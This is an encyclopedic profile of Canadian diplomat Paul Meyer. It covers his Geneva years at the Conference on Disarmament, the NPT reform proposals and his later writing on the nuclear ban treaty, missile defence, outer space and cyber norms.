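# Paul Meyer: Canadian disarmament ambassador and Simon Fraser University fellow

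## Career in the Canadian foreign service, to 2010

Paul Meyer is a retired Canadian diplomat who spent 35 years in the foreign service. From 2003 to 2007 he was Canada's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva and to the Conference on Disarmament (CD), the 65-state forum there for negotiating disarmament treaties. Since 2011 he has taught at Simon Fraser University in Vancouver and written about nuclear weapons, outer space and cyberspace. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) also lists him as a senior fellow in its profile *Paul Meyer*.

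The Conference on Disarmament negotiated no treaty during Meyer's four years there, and his experience of that deadlock is the main reason for someone who doesn't know him to read his work. He saw how a standing body of diplomats can go for years without starting its work. He also spoke for Canada as it tried to give one treaty stronger institutions and to move other subjects out of the Conference. He has continued to write about the deadlock since, increasingly impatiently.

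### The Conference on Disarmament and the First Committee

The Conference on Disarmament (CD) dates from 1978, when the UN General Assembly held its first special session on disarmament. *Bringing the UN Disarmament Machinery Back to Life*, a policy brief from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), credits the CD and its predecessors with the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Members finished the test-ban text in 1996 and have not produced a treaty since.

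The Conference's members decide everything by consensus, so a decision passes only if no member state objects. Disarmament Insight, a blog on disarmament diplomacy, traces this rule to the 1978 session and to rule 18 of the Conference's rules of procedure. The consensus requirement applies to procedure as well as substance. Each year members easily adopt an agenda, then try to adopt a programme of work, which determines which subjects get a working body and whether that body may negotiate or only discuss. Without a programme there are no working bodies, and so no negotiation. Even a mandate that everyone has accepted lapses at the end of the year. A state can therefore block negotiations on a treaty it dislikes by objecting to the programme of work, without ever having to vote against the treaty.

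In New York the General Assembly handles disarmament through its First Committee, where states can vote. Johnson (2005) explained in *UN First Committee 2005* that any UN member may sponsor a resolution, and that one adopted by a majority then goes to the full Assembly for another vote. The Assembly can also set up its own negotiations. This made the First Committee the obvious place for anyone who had given up on the CD.

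### Postings

Meyer was posted to Oslo, Moscow, Brussels (at NATO), Washington, Tokyo and then Geneva, according to the Centre for International Policy Studies (CIPS) in Ottawa. Between postings abroad, he held positions at the foreign ministry's headquarters, including Director General for International Security from 1998 to 2001. In 1998 he gave evidence to a parliamentary committee studying Canada's nuclear policy. After Geneva he returned to headquarters as Director General for Security and Intelligence from 2007 to 2010.

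In his Geneva post, Meyer led Canada's delegations to the CD, to the First Committee in New York and to meetings of the parties to the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention. The post also covered human rights, and Meyer (2006) spoke as head of Canada's delegation on the draft Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. In December 2004 he was the witness before the House of Commons foreign affairs committee for a study of disarmament (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2004), and he later returned to update the committee.

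### How one objection stopped the Conference

While still ambassador, Meyer described the deadlock in the Arms Control Association's *The Conference on Disarmament* (2006). The dispute was almost entirely about four subjects. One was a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in warheads. Another was nuclear disarmament, and a third was how to keep an arms race from starting in space, a subject known at the UN as PAROS. The last was "negative security assurances", in which nuclear-armed states promise never to use their nuclear weapons, or threaten to, against states that have none.

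Developing countries gave priority to nuclear disarmament and developed countries to the fissile material treaty, while Russia and China cared most about preventing an arms race in outer space (PAROS). A programme of work can include all four items on the list, but the United States insisted on one with only the fissile material treaty, and Russia and China demanded that it address PAROS, so no draft could satisfy all three.

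In January 2006, China said it could not support a compromise programme that Peru had put forward. According to Reaching Critical Will (2006), a group that monitors the talks, China said it had already made "significant concessions" to accept an earlier compromise, known as the A5 proposal, and that Peru's text had a weaker mandate on outer space. Under the consensus rule, China could block the programme alone, without showing that it was bad for anyone else.

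Americans complained about this "linkage" of one subject to another. Meyer replied that others could just as well call it respect for their concerns, and that in a forum run by consensus "there needs to be something for everyone". On space, most states were on his side. The latest General Assembly resolution asking the Conference on Disarmament to set up a committee on preventing an arms race in outer space had 166 votes in favour and one against, from the United States. (Israel and Côte d'Ivoire abstained, though Côte d'Ivoire's delegates said afterwards that they had meant to vote yes.) The American view of the Conference's problems was much like his, but the two sides disagreed about whose priorities should give way. In *The Conference on Disarmament*, Stephen Rademaker, the US assistant secretary of state responsible for disarmament, endorsed the finding of a task force mandated by Congress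 that the body had spent most of its time for nearly a decade "wrangling over priorities and procedural matters".

### The NPT's "institutional deficit"

Canada was working on a related weakness in the NPT at the same time. The treaty's parties hold a Review Conference only every five years. In between, they hold preparatory meetings with a narrow mandate, where in practice they put off hard questions until the next Review Conference. The Government of Canada's *Canada's Approach to the 2005 NPT Review Conference* (2005) cites the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests and North Korea's announcement in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, the first such withdrawal in the treaty's history, as two occasions when this mattered. The parties had no suitable meeting at which to respond together on either occasion.

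Canada called this the treaty's "institutional deficit" and proposed a remedy in a working paper for the 2004 preparatory session. The parties would hold a one-week conference every year with the power to make decisions, and could call extraordinary meetings when something threatened the treaty. A small standing bureau, elected at each Review Conference and serving until the next, would provide continuity and could also call extraordinary meetings. The annual conference would run a week longer in the last year or two of each cycle to prepare for the Review Conference. To limit costs, the proposal kept the total meeting time between Review Conferences at six weeks, as before, and relied on the UN disarmament department's existing resources for support. A companion proposal would require every party to report each year on how it was carrying out the treaty, which would give the annual conference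 material to discuss.

*Fiddling While Rome Burns?* (Simpson and Nielsen, 2004) recorded several objections to the proposal. Some states thought NPT meetings had more important things to deal with. Others wanted only the Review Conference to have the power to decide. A third group held that emergencies belonged to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency and to the UN Security Council, and that another body would only slow them down. Canada replied that a meeting of the parties would complement the Agency and the Council by giving the view of the whole membership. The third objection still has some force, because it is hard to see how nearly 190 states would reach a common view quickly. The proposal also kept the habit of deciding by consensus, so more meetings would have given the parties more chances to decide, but each decision would still have been open to objection.

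The failure of the 2005 Review Conference, which had four weeks and full powers, supported this point. In his closing speech, *Concluding Statement at 7th NPT Review Conference*, Meyer (2005) complained of "procedural brinkmanship" and warned delegates against turning the conference into "a theatre where we play at nuclear non-proliferation or disarmament". He repeated the call for an authoritative annual meeting of at least one week. He also said that if the CD could not make progress soon, states would have to consider taking some of its work to other institutions, as Canada tried to do that autumn.

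Canada continued to pursue the NPT proposals after Meyer left Geneva. For the 2010 Review Conference it found 16 co-sponsors, including Germany, Japan, Mexico and Nigeria, and scaled the proposals back to three annual decision-making conferences in each five-year cycle, a "Chairs' Circle" of past, present and incoming chairs, and a support unit that would begin with one officer. Ernie Regehr's *The NPT Review Conference II* (Disarming Conflict, 2010) reports that the parties rejected the annual conferences, which the final document does not mention. They encouraged past and serving chairs to be available to incoming ones on a voluntary basis, and recommended a dedicated staff officer. Canada had planned to pay for the support unit by cutting the total number of meeting days, but the calendar did not change, so the money had to come from special contributions.

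A later article in the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* put annual decision-making conferences and the support unit among several "bizarre notions" and called it fortunate that the parties had accepted none of them. That is a little too sweeping, given the staff officer of 2010, but it is right about the annual conferences. Meyer took the other side in *Overcoming the NPT's "institutional deficit"* (2020), his account of Canada's decade-long effort, and attributed the opposition to quarters "less interested in having more effective tools of accountability". That probably fits the states that wanted no decisions between Review Conferences. It is less fair to those who worried about overlap with the Security Council, an objection that a government could hold in good faith. Meyer's *Requiem for a Treaty* (2026) reported the third failed Review Conference in a row, which reflects poorly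 on the existing arrangements but does not settle the argument.

### The attempt to go round the Conference, 2005

In October 2005 Canada, Brazil, Kenya, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden circulated a draft resolution in the First Committee. Rebecca Johnson of the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, attended the session and described the plan in *Enhanced Participation and Politicking* (Johnson 2005). The General Assembly would set up four committees in Geneva, open to all states. Two would "negotiate", one on a fissile material treaty and one on security assurances, while the other two would "deal with" nuclear disarmament and the prevention of an arms race in outer space (PAROS), a vaguer verb that left open how much they would do.

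These were the four subjects on which the CD was stuck, and the sponsors were careful not to present the plan as a replacement for the CD. The committees would sit only until the CD agreed on a programme of work, and would then hand over their work to it. A majority in New York could set up the committees, so a single state could no longer prevent work from beginning.

Johnson reports that the United States, Britain and France formally protested to the six governments and lobbied NATO and EU members inclined to support the draft. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also opposed it. The United States sent capitals a brief arguing that the plan would destroy both the CD and the First Committee. Johnson found these arguments far from convincing, and thought it ironic that the states that had been blocking the CD were now among its defenders.

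The six sponsors never tabled the draft, and accounts of why differ. According to Johnson, they held back largely out of deference to the six ambassadors due to preside over the CD in 2006, who had a joint plan and asked for time. Canada and Mexico gave notice that the proposal could return in a year if the CD made too little progress. Meyer recalled long afterwards that powerful states had made representations at a senior level in Ottawa, that the Canadian delegation soon received instructions not to table the text, and that the other sponsors then backed away.

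Both accounts can be true. Pressure on capitals gave the sponsors a strong reason to stop, and the request from the incoming presidents made stopping respectable. Meyer's version carries weight because he led the delegation that received the instructions, though he wrote it many years later and as an interested party. It also fits a detail in Johnson's own report, which says that in the same session Canada chose not to put forward a resolution on a fissile material treaty, to avoid a confrontation with the United States and Britain. If Meyer is right, the First Committee's majority rule was never tested, because the objectors could press the lead sponsor's government directly and did not need a veto in New York.

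### The six presidents and the agreement of 2009

The presidents' plan went ahead. The CD's presidency rotates among six members each year, and until then each had acted alone. In 2006 Poland, South Korea, Romania, Russia, Senegal and Slovakia agreed on a common timetable, with one week of focused discussion for each of the seven agenda items. Because the timetable only organized debate, it needed no formal decision and nobody could block it.

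Meyer gave it a mixed review in his article for the Arms Control Association. Experts came from capitals, delegations wrote useful papers, and in May the United States put forward a draft fissile material treaty after long taking no position in the CD. But work on each subject stopped when its week was over, and a treaty ripe for negotiation got the same time as an agenda item on which nobody had a proposal. Nothing said had official standing, so there was no formal way to carry it forward. The Conference, which often met for only one or two half-days a week, closed its 2006 session without a programme of work. UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Adopts Report for 2006* (2006) records that many speakers lamented this.

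Canada suggested a three-part programme for 2007: negotiations on fissile material, discussions on PAROS, and discussions on nuclear disarmament, including security assurances. Each camp could then tell its capital that the CD was addressing its subject. Meyer was hopeful, writing that there was nothing wrong at the CD "that a little concerted diplomacy cannot fix". Rademaker had said in May that the CD could go on discussing other issues while it negotiated on fissile material, which seemed compatible with the Canadian plan.

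On 29 May 2009, with Meyer back in Ottawa, the Conference adopted a programme of work, its first in 11 years. The programme was much like the Canadian plan. According to UNIDIR's *Breaking the Ice in the Conference on Disarmament*, members agreed to negotiate on fissile material, hold substantive discussions on PAROS and security assurances, and exchange views on nuclear disarmament. But the Conference never carried out the programme. It seems that a better-balanced package was not enough, because a state that did not want the fissile material treaty had as many chances to object after the programme was adopted as before.

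### His later judgment, and the case for consensus

Meyer's tone changed after he left government, and he no longer shows the confidence in a little diplomacy that he expressed in 2006. Meyer (2016), in *Sunnier times for Canada's disarmament diplomacy*, remarked that the only thing more shocking than the CD's dysfunction was "the willingness of leading states to tolerate it". He set out the full argument in "Does the Conference on Disarmament have a future?", an article highlighted in Simon Fraser University's *Research Spotlight*. He now calls the proceedings a charade and blames an extreme form of the consensus rule and members who put national preference ahead of any common result.

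Meyer thinks secrecy makes the problem worse. Regional groups consider a draft programme behind closed doors, and the annual report records only that there was no consensus, so a state can block the work of the other 64 without outsiders learning its name. States also have many chances to block work. His best example is from February 2018, when the conference's Sri Lankan president gavelled through a programme of work before the usual objectors had reacted. The programme still needed consensus on coordinators for its working bodies and a schedule of meetings, and the objectors soon used that requirement to stop it.

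Meyer's remedy is to negotiate these subjects outside the Conference on Disarmament, as states have done before. The General Assembly authorised the negotiations that led to the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, and groups of willing states produced the bans on landmines and cluster munitions at their own conferences. In OpenCanada, a Canadian foreign-policy magazine, Meyer called for "new or re-tooled diplomatic vehicles" for disarmament. Others who knew the Conference from inside had come to similar conclusions. In *Transforming the Conference on Disarmament*, King, a former US diplomat, wrote that the overriding need for consensus had left the Conference "a hollow shell", and thought it too late for mere reform.

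The case for keeping the rule is that all the nuclear-armed states belong to the CD, and they can accept membership because nobody there can outvote them. A disarmament treaty does not remove any weapons if the states that own them refuse to join. The forums Meyer prefers have this problem. Meyer (2017) himself writes in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* that the nuclear-weapon states and their allies shunned the talks that led to the TPNW. By late 2005 the landmine ban had 147 parties, but the United States and Russia had not joined.

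Consensus has not reliably brought those states into treaties either. India blocked the test-ban treaty in the CD in 1996, so supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it. A quarter of a century later it was still not in force, because states whose ratification it requires had not ratified it. A treaty without the main military powers can still change what other states do. Johnson claimed roughly this for the landmine ban when she credited it with the force of an international norm. The argument for the CD would be stronger if the nuclear-armed states used their protected seats to negotiate.

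Members of the Conference on Disarmament (CD) have kept the consensus rule. A Conference text in a briefing book from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) affirms negotiation "on the basis of the rule of consensus" and recognises the "longstanding impasse" on starting negotiations. Canada still works for change from within. A statement from its foreign ministry, now called Global Affairs Canada, urges members to challenge the status quo and asks them not to treat such calls as hostile. Meyer would reply that alternatives to the CD already exist and that governments lack the will to use them. His evidence includes his own government's retreat in 2005.

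## University, Pugwash and writing on nuclear weapons and space, since 2011

Since leaving government, Meyer has spent much of his time publicly criticising Canadian policy. He has been a fellow in international security and an adjunct professor at Simon Fraser University since 2011, and he teaches an undergraduate course on diplomacy there. According to the university, the fellowship exists to develop ideas for cooperative security, which means reducing danger through agreed restraint and shared information rather than military advantage.

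Meyer is also a founding fellow of the Outer Space Institute, a network of space experts, and a senior adviser to ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on conflict in cyberspace. His senior fellowship at UNIDIR covers its programmes on weapons of mass destruction and on space security.

His main base outside the universities is Pugwash. The movement began in 1957, when nuclear scientists from East and West met in the Nova Scotia village of that name, and it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Its Canadian affiliate, the Canadian Pugwash Group, campaigns on nuclear weapons and climate change. Meyer joined the group in 2011, served as vice-chair from 2013 to 2017 and as chair from 2017 to 2021, according to CIPS, and remains a director. (The Toda Peace Institute and Policy Options still list him as chair, which is out of date.)

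### Where he publishes

Most of Meyer's articles are short and aimed at Canadians who follow foreign policy. He writes for the CIPS blog at the University of Ottawa, the policy magazine Policy Options and OpenCanada. In *Trump's Golden Dome*, published by OpenCanada in May 2025, he attacks an American missile defence plan. In December 2023 the Hill Times, a newspaper that covers federal politics, published his article on Canada's absence from a disarmament meeting.

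In *US space force risks undermining space security* (Jane's Intelligence Review, 2018), Meyer argued that the United States was disregarding the principle that space is for peaceful purposes. In a paper published by the Toda Peace Institute, he urged Canada to join the TPNW. The Journal for Peace and Nuclear Disarmament published his 2022 award lecture.

Meyer's article in International Journal, *George Ignatieff* (2023), is about a predecessor whose career was much like his own. Ignatieff (1913–1989) was ambassador to NATO and the UN, and from 1969 to 1972 he represented Canada in the forum that became the CD. He later took university posts and helped lead Canadian Pugwash. Ignatieff wanted a committee of experts to guide Canada's arms control policy, and Meyer considers some of his proposals as relevant now as they were half a century ago. Meyer makes a similar complaint about today's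 foreign ministry, which he thinks has let its disarmament expertise decline.

### The case for joining the nuclear ban

The TPNW bans possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. The much weaker NPT obliges its parties to negotiate on disarmament but does not address possession or use, as Meyer pointed out in *Canada, NATO, & The Nuclear Ban Treaty*, an interview with the CDA Institute, a Canadian defence think tank. Chemical and biological weapons are already comprehensively banned, so supporters of the TPNW say that it fills a "legal gap". In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, with one against and one abstaining. It entered into force in January 2021 without any nuclear-armed state and without Canada, which had stayed away from the negotiations.

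Meyer doubts nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. In his award lecture, *Nuclear Threats and Canada's Disarmament Diplomacy* (2022), he said that nobody can establish empirically whether deterrence works, while evidence of accidents and close calls is ample. He also thinks the older route to disarmament, multilateral negotiation under the NPT, has failed. By his account, it has not eliminated a single warhead, and all cuts so far came from talks between Washington and Moscow. He rejects the argument that the times are too dangerous for negotiation, because governments concluded most major arms control agreements during the Cold War.

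Canada cannot simply sign the nuclear ban treaty, because it belongs to NATO, which relies on nuclear deterrence. In the Policy Options article *The nuclear ban treaty is entering into force* (2020), Meyer set out the Canadian Pugwash Group's proposal for dealing with this conflict. Canada would declare its support for the treaty and start preparing to join, while trying to persuade NATO to bring its nuclear policy into line. NATO decides by consensus, so the attempt might well fail, in which case Canada could disavow nuclear deterrence on its own and remain in the alliance. Meyer argues that NATO's 1949 founding treaty does not mention nuclear weapons, and that the alliance's nuclear stance is a policy members can change rather than a treaty obligation. He cites as precedents Pierre Trudeau's decision to end any nuclear weapons role for Canada, and the national "footnotes" in which other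 allies recorded dissent from NATO statements.

The government disagrees. According to Regehr's *Canada and the Audacity of a Ban on Nuclear Weapons* (2021), its most recent statement at the time criticized the treaty for having no credible provisions for monitoring and verification and for being inconsistent with Canada's collective defence obligations. Officials have also called the treaty ineffective because no nuclear-armed state supports it. NATO objects that the treaty ignores the worsening security environment, leaves out the states that pose the main threats, and would undermine the NPT, according to Chatham House's *NATO's concerns about TPNW* (2021), which drew these objections from two alliance statements.

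Meyer finds most of this criticism weak. On verification, he says that the nuclear-armed states would have ridiculed rules written without them, and that each would need its own arrangements on joining anyway. That is reasonable, but it means the treaty does not yet specify how anyone would check that a rival had disarmed. He says the ban is one way of fulfilling the NPT's disarmament clause. On effectiveness, he answers that the treaty is meant to stigmatise nuclear weapons over the long term. In 2020 he cited the landmine ban, which he said had improved the behaviour of China, Russia and the United States although none of them had signed it. Russia's heavy use of mines in Ukraine since 2022 weakens that example.

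Meyer accepts that the real obstacle is deterrence. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks states' compliance with the treaty, found Canada's conduct in 2022 compatible with every prohibition in the treaty's first article except the one on assisting, encouraging or inducing others to do what the treaty bans. Joining would be practically easy because Canada has no nuclear weapons to give up. But Canada would have to stop endorsing a nuclear threat that its allies regard as part of their common defence, which is a much bigger step than a footnote. Meyer is probably right that NATO's founding treaty would permit this. However, his plan depends on Canada's influence over the alliance's nuclear policy, and it is unclear whether Canada would keep much of that influence after joining.

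### Observing the treaty's meetings

Meyer has also asked Canada to take the smaller step of attending the TPNW's meetings as an observer, which carries none of the treaty's obligations. Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands, all NATO members, observed the first meeting in Vienna in June 2022, but Canada refused, in Meyer's words "mumbling about NATO commitments". Canada also missed the second meeting. In *A lost opportunity for 'pragmatic diplomacy'*, Meyer (2023) criticised the foreign minister, Mélanie Joly, for this, as she had promised pragmatic diplomacy in a speech a month earlier. In December 2024 a foreign ministry official told a parliamentary committee that they knew of no plan to send anyone to the third meeting (openparliament.ca, 2024).

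The treaty's first Review Conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Heather McPherson, a Canadian MP who went to New York for it, wrote in *Doomsday Clock set at 85 Seconds to Midnight* (2026) that the government had sent no delegation and nobody from Global Affairs Canada. Teige (2026), in *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks*, reported that Norway, also a NATO member, had been an observer in 2022 and 2023 but stayed away in 2025 and was absent again at the opening. Norway's absence weakens Meyer's best argument for observing, which was that other NATO members did it.

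At the conference, the parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus and agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) quotes the declaration's criticism of "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies".

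The NPT's parties had failed to agree on anything earlier in the year, even after negotiators weakened the text. OpenCanada reported that negotiators had reduced a proposed duty on nuclear-weapon states to report on their disarmament to "welcoming" whatever they chose to provide. The comparison makes the TPNW look somewhat better than it should, because its parties already agree about nuclear weapons and the states that would object did not take part. The declaration also makes it clearer than before that a government cannot join the treaty and still rely on deterrence.

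### The 2022 award lecture

In 2022 Meyer received the Distinguished Achievement award of Canadians for a Nuclear Weapons Convention, a civil society initiative backed by more than 1,000 recipients of the Order of Canada. The University of Ottawa describes the initiative as a project of the Canadian Pugwash Group, so the award came from people he had worked with for years. He gave the award lecture at the university on 28 November 2022 and proposed five actions for the Canadian government.

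1. **Treat the TPNW with more respect.** Meyer did not ask for immediate signature here. He wanted Ottawa to stop claiming that the treaty undermines the NPT, and to stop snubbing the states that support it.
2. **Work to change NATO's nuclear policy.** Canada should encourage the alliance to adopt "No First Use", a commitment to use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack.
3. **Lead with like-minded states.** His example was the Stockholm Initiative, a group of 16 countries that Sweden brought together to strengthen the NPT. It had held six ministerial meetings since 2019, and no Canadian minister had attended any of them. Meyer suggested that Canada host one.
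4. **Take the fissile material treaty to the UN General Assembly.** Canada has long championed a ban on producing material for warheads, but insists on negotiating it in the CD.
5. **Consult civil society regularly again.** The ministry used to hold annual consultations with outside experts and had dropped them. Meyer said that it had become hard even to obtain routine Canadian statements.

A shorter version that CIPS published in December 2022 leaves out the fifth.

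Meyer's position on NATO had some parliamentary support. In June 2018 the House of Commons defence committee unanimously recommended that Canada take a leading role within the alliance in creating the conditions for a world free of nuclear weapons. The government said it agreed, but Meyer could find no sign that it then acted on the recommendation. The strategy NATO adopted in 2022 left nuclear policy much as it was. No First Use would also be hard to achieve. By Meyer's account, only China and India had declared such a doctrine, and the United States, Britain and France would all have to accept it before NATO could.

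Of Meyer's proposals, the one on fissile material draws most on his years in Geneva. He pointed out that Britain went straight to the General Assembly when it wanted results on the arms trade and space threats. Canada could do the same without quarrelling with NATO over deterrence, since all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT say they support a fissile material treaty. They still disagree about its scope, mainly whether it should cover existing stockpiles. Canada has led several expert studies of such questions, but Meyer thinks only real negotiations will settle them.

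The Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons' *Letter to PM Carney* (2026) echoes his suggestion about the Stockholm Initiative. It asks the prime minister to convene the Initiative's members, together with those of a similar group to which Canada belongs, before that year's NPT Review Conference.

### Against joining Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of "Golden Dome", a system to defend the United States against missiles of every kind. He later put its cost at $175 billion and said it could be working before he left office. He said Canada could take part for $61 billion, then soon raised the price to $71 billion. Meyer's *Canada Shouldn't Buy into the Mirage of "Golden Dome"*, a CIPS post of June 2025, urged the Canadian government to decline politely.

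He argued first that the shield would not work. After decades of development, the existing American ground-based system hits its target in about half of its tests, and those tests are heavily scripted and leave out the decoys that a real attacker would use. He also thought it would be dangerous. Rivals would build more missiles to be sure that some got through. In a crisis, a state that feared losing most of its missiles to a first strike, and the rest to the shield, would be under pressure to fire early. On cost, he cited a Congressional Budget Office estimate of more than $500 billion over twenty years for the space-based parts alone, against one or two North Korean missiles. (That figure is the top of the office's range.)

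Meyer argues that a missile shield would be useless but would still frighten Russia and China. They would respond to the mere pursuit of one, he says, because they cannot count on its failing. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty sharply restricted such defences, and in his account Russia and China expanded their offensive forces after the United States abandoned it in 2002.

Others see advantages for Canada. Queen's University's *Missile defence will not defend Canada* rejects the idea, but also presents the case that Canada would have a say in its own defence instead of depending on American systems, and that an enemy might not attack if it doubted it would succeed. *Canada's Role in the Golden Dome*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the project could help Canada's security strategy, but that nobody yet knows what Canada's involvement would look like or how much protection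 it would get.

Meyer would instead spend the money on modernising NORAD, the joint Canadian-American air defence command, with better early warning and defences against cruise and hypersonic missiles. This would give Canada a useful role without a strategic shield, and it is close to what earlier governments chose. According to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Why is Mark Carney backing Trump's Golden Doom space weapons plan*, Brian Mulroney declined to join Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme and Paul Martin declined to join George W. Bush's. The weak point in Meyer's plan is that Canadian sensors could supply data to the American shield even if Canada does not formally join.

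### Rival plans for space

Golden Dome would put interceptors in orbit. Meyer has long argued that missile defence, nuclear arms control and space security cannot be separated, and he called them a "devil's triangle" in an interview with SpaceWatch.Global. His study for UNIDIR, *Space Dossier 6*, is about missile defence and space.

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans military activity on the Moon and weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but it does not ban other weapons in orbit. Every year since 1981 the General Assembly has passed a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space (PAROS) that calls for further measures. In 2020 the vote was 185 to 2, with the United States and Israel against. Meyer thinks the resolution has become a ritual, because governments vote for it and then disagree about what the measures should be.

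His CIPS post of November 2024, *Dueling Diplomacy on Outer Space Security*, describes two camps. Russia and China want a treaty banning weapons in space and the use of force against space objects, and have had a draft before the CD since 2008. The United States and its allies prefer voluntary steps to build confidence. They say the draft lacks workable definitions and any means of verification, and ignores weapons fired at satellites from the ground. Russia and China reply that a verification protocol could come later and that the ban on force would cover ground-based weapons. But they insist on negotiating in the CD, where the consensus rule protects them and the draft has received no sustained attention.

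In 2024 the dispute reached the Security Council. The United States had accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit, which Russia denied. In April the United States sought a resolution reaffirming the existing ban on such weapons. Russia tried to widen the text to cover all weapons in space, failed, and vetoed it. In October the United States and its partners took a similar resolution to the General Assembly's First Committee, where Russia again proposed adding "any other kinds of weapons". The sponsors warned that they would withdraw their support if the amendments passed, and the amendments were defeated by 66 votes to 41, with 49 abstentions. The resolution then passed by 159 votes to 5. Meyer blames both sides for scoring points against each other.

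### An optional protocol to the Outer Space Treaty

Meyer proposed his own solution in *Could an optional protocol be the way to stop the weaponization of outer space?*, written after the 2020 vote. By then two compromises had also failed. The European Union had drafted a voluntary code of conduct, which collapsed in 2015 when Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa objected to how it was being negotiated. Canada had suggested in 2009 that states pledge not to put weapons in space, test weapons destructively against satellites or use a satellite as a weapon, but it did little to promote the idea.

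An optional protocol is a separate agreement attached to an existing treaty that binds only the states that accept it. The proposed protocol would extend the Outer Space Treaty's ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit to weapons of every kind. The treaty's text would stay as it is, so nobody could use the negotiations to weaken it. States could start negotiating in the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. If they could not reach consensus there, they could ask the General Assembly to set up a negotiation by majority vote, or hold their own conference. Meyer cites existing models, including the protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

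A space weapon is hard to define because almost any satellite that can manoeuvre could ram another. Meyer would either improve on the definition in the Russian and Chinese draft or do without one, and he notes that the NPT never defines a nuclear weapon. That comparison is limited, because governments can generally agree on what a nuclear weapon is, whereas a satellite built to repair others might look just like one built to disable them.

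This also makes verification harder. Meyer believes that governments and companies can already track objects in space well enough to detect violations, and that the barriers are "more likely political than technical". He cites a 2020 accusation by the United States, based on its own monitoring, that Russia had tested a weapon in orbit. That case shows that a major power can spot suspicious behaviour after a launch, but not that anyone could tell beforehand what a satellite was for, or that other states could check the accuser's evidence. Experts are doubtful even about verifying the existing ban on placing nuclear weapons in space. At a meeting described in *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, one participant called the Outer Space Treaty "an arms control treaty without a verification regime", and few thought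 a formal verification protocol feasible at present.

Meyer would leave ground-based weapons for a second stage, since including them would bring in American missile interceptors, which Washington has always refused to negotiate away. This makes the protocol easier to agree on, but a protocol limited to weapons placed in space would not have prohibited the missile tests in which China (2007), the United States (2008), India (2019) and Russia (2021) each destroyed a satellite.

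He hopes Canada and other middle powers will start the process, and that wide support will create a norm even if the United States, Russia and China stay out. The 2024 votes suggest this would be difficult. Russia sought much the same extension in its amendments as Meyer does in his protocol, and many governments now associate the idea with an attempt to spoil an American resolution. The United States has a further reason to refuse, because the protocol would outlaw Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors.

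A ban on destructive tests against satellites may have better prospects. Meyer called it "low hanging fruit" in the SpaceWatch.Global interview, since the debris threatens every country's satellites, including the tester's own. He did not much mind whether the ban was legally binding, so long as states agreed on what they would stop doing.

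## ICT4Peace and rules for state conduct in cyberspace, since 2010

Governments have agreed on a list of things they should not do to each other in cyberspace. Meyer's main complaint is that governments that break these rules never have to explain themselves. He has worked on this problem since 2010 as senior adviser to the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, which began in 2003 as a project on using information and communication technology (ICT) in peacebuilding and relief work. The foundation took up cyber security in 2007. According to Digital Watch's *ICT for Peace Foundation*, the foundation also trains officials from developing countries to write national cyber strategies and take part in UN negotiations.

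*ICT4Peace and the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on International Cybersecurity* (Meyer, 2021) collects the foundation's contributions to one round of UN talks. In the foreword, Daniel Stauffacher, the foundation's president and a former Swiss ambassador, credits Meyer with "practically all the commentaries, submissions and statements" in the volume. Stauffacher signed some of these texts, so they give the foundation's position as much as Meyer's. The two most important, a plan for reviewing states' conduct and an assessment of the talks, carry Meyer's name.

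### From an agenda item to 11 norms

Cyber security has been on the General Assembly's agenda since 1998, when Russia proposed a resolution on it. The First Committee, where Meyer once led Canada's delegation, handles the subject. For years the Assembly left it to groups of governmental experts (GGEs), usually 15 to 25 people named by selected governments, who met in private and could issue a report only if everyone agreed. The first group, in 2004 and 2005, could not agree. One dispute was over whether security meant only protecting computer systems or also controlling the information that crosses borders through them.

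That dispute continued. In 2011 Russia and China proposed a code of conduct that recognised each state's right to protect its "information space". In *The Struggle for Cyber Peace*, a talk he gave in Bern, Meyer (2018) asked whether such a right would let a government treat an NGO's critical commentary as sabotage.

Later expert groups did agree on reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015. The 2013 report established that international law applies in cyberspace but did not work out how. The 2015 report listed 11 voluntary norms of state conduct, which are not legally binding. Under these norms, a state should not damage critical infrastructure, attack another country's computer emergency response teams (the first responders to cyber incidents), use proxies, or knowingly let others use its territory for malicious activity. The General Assembly endorsed the list by consensus the same year. Meyer regards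 it as the high point of the process, and states have not added a norm since.

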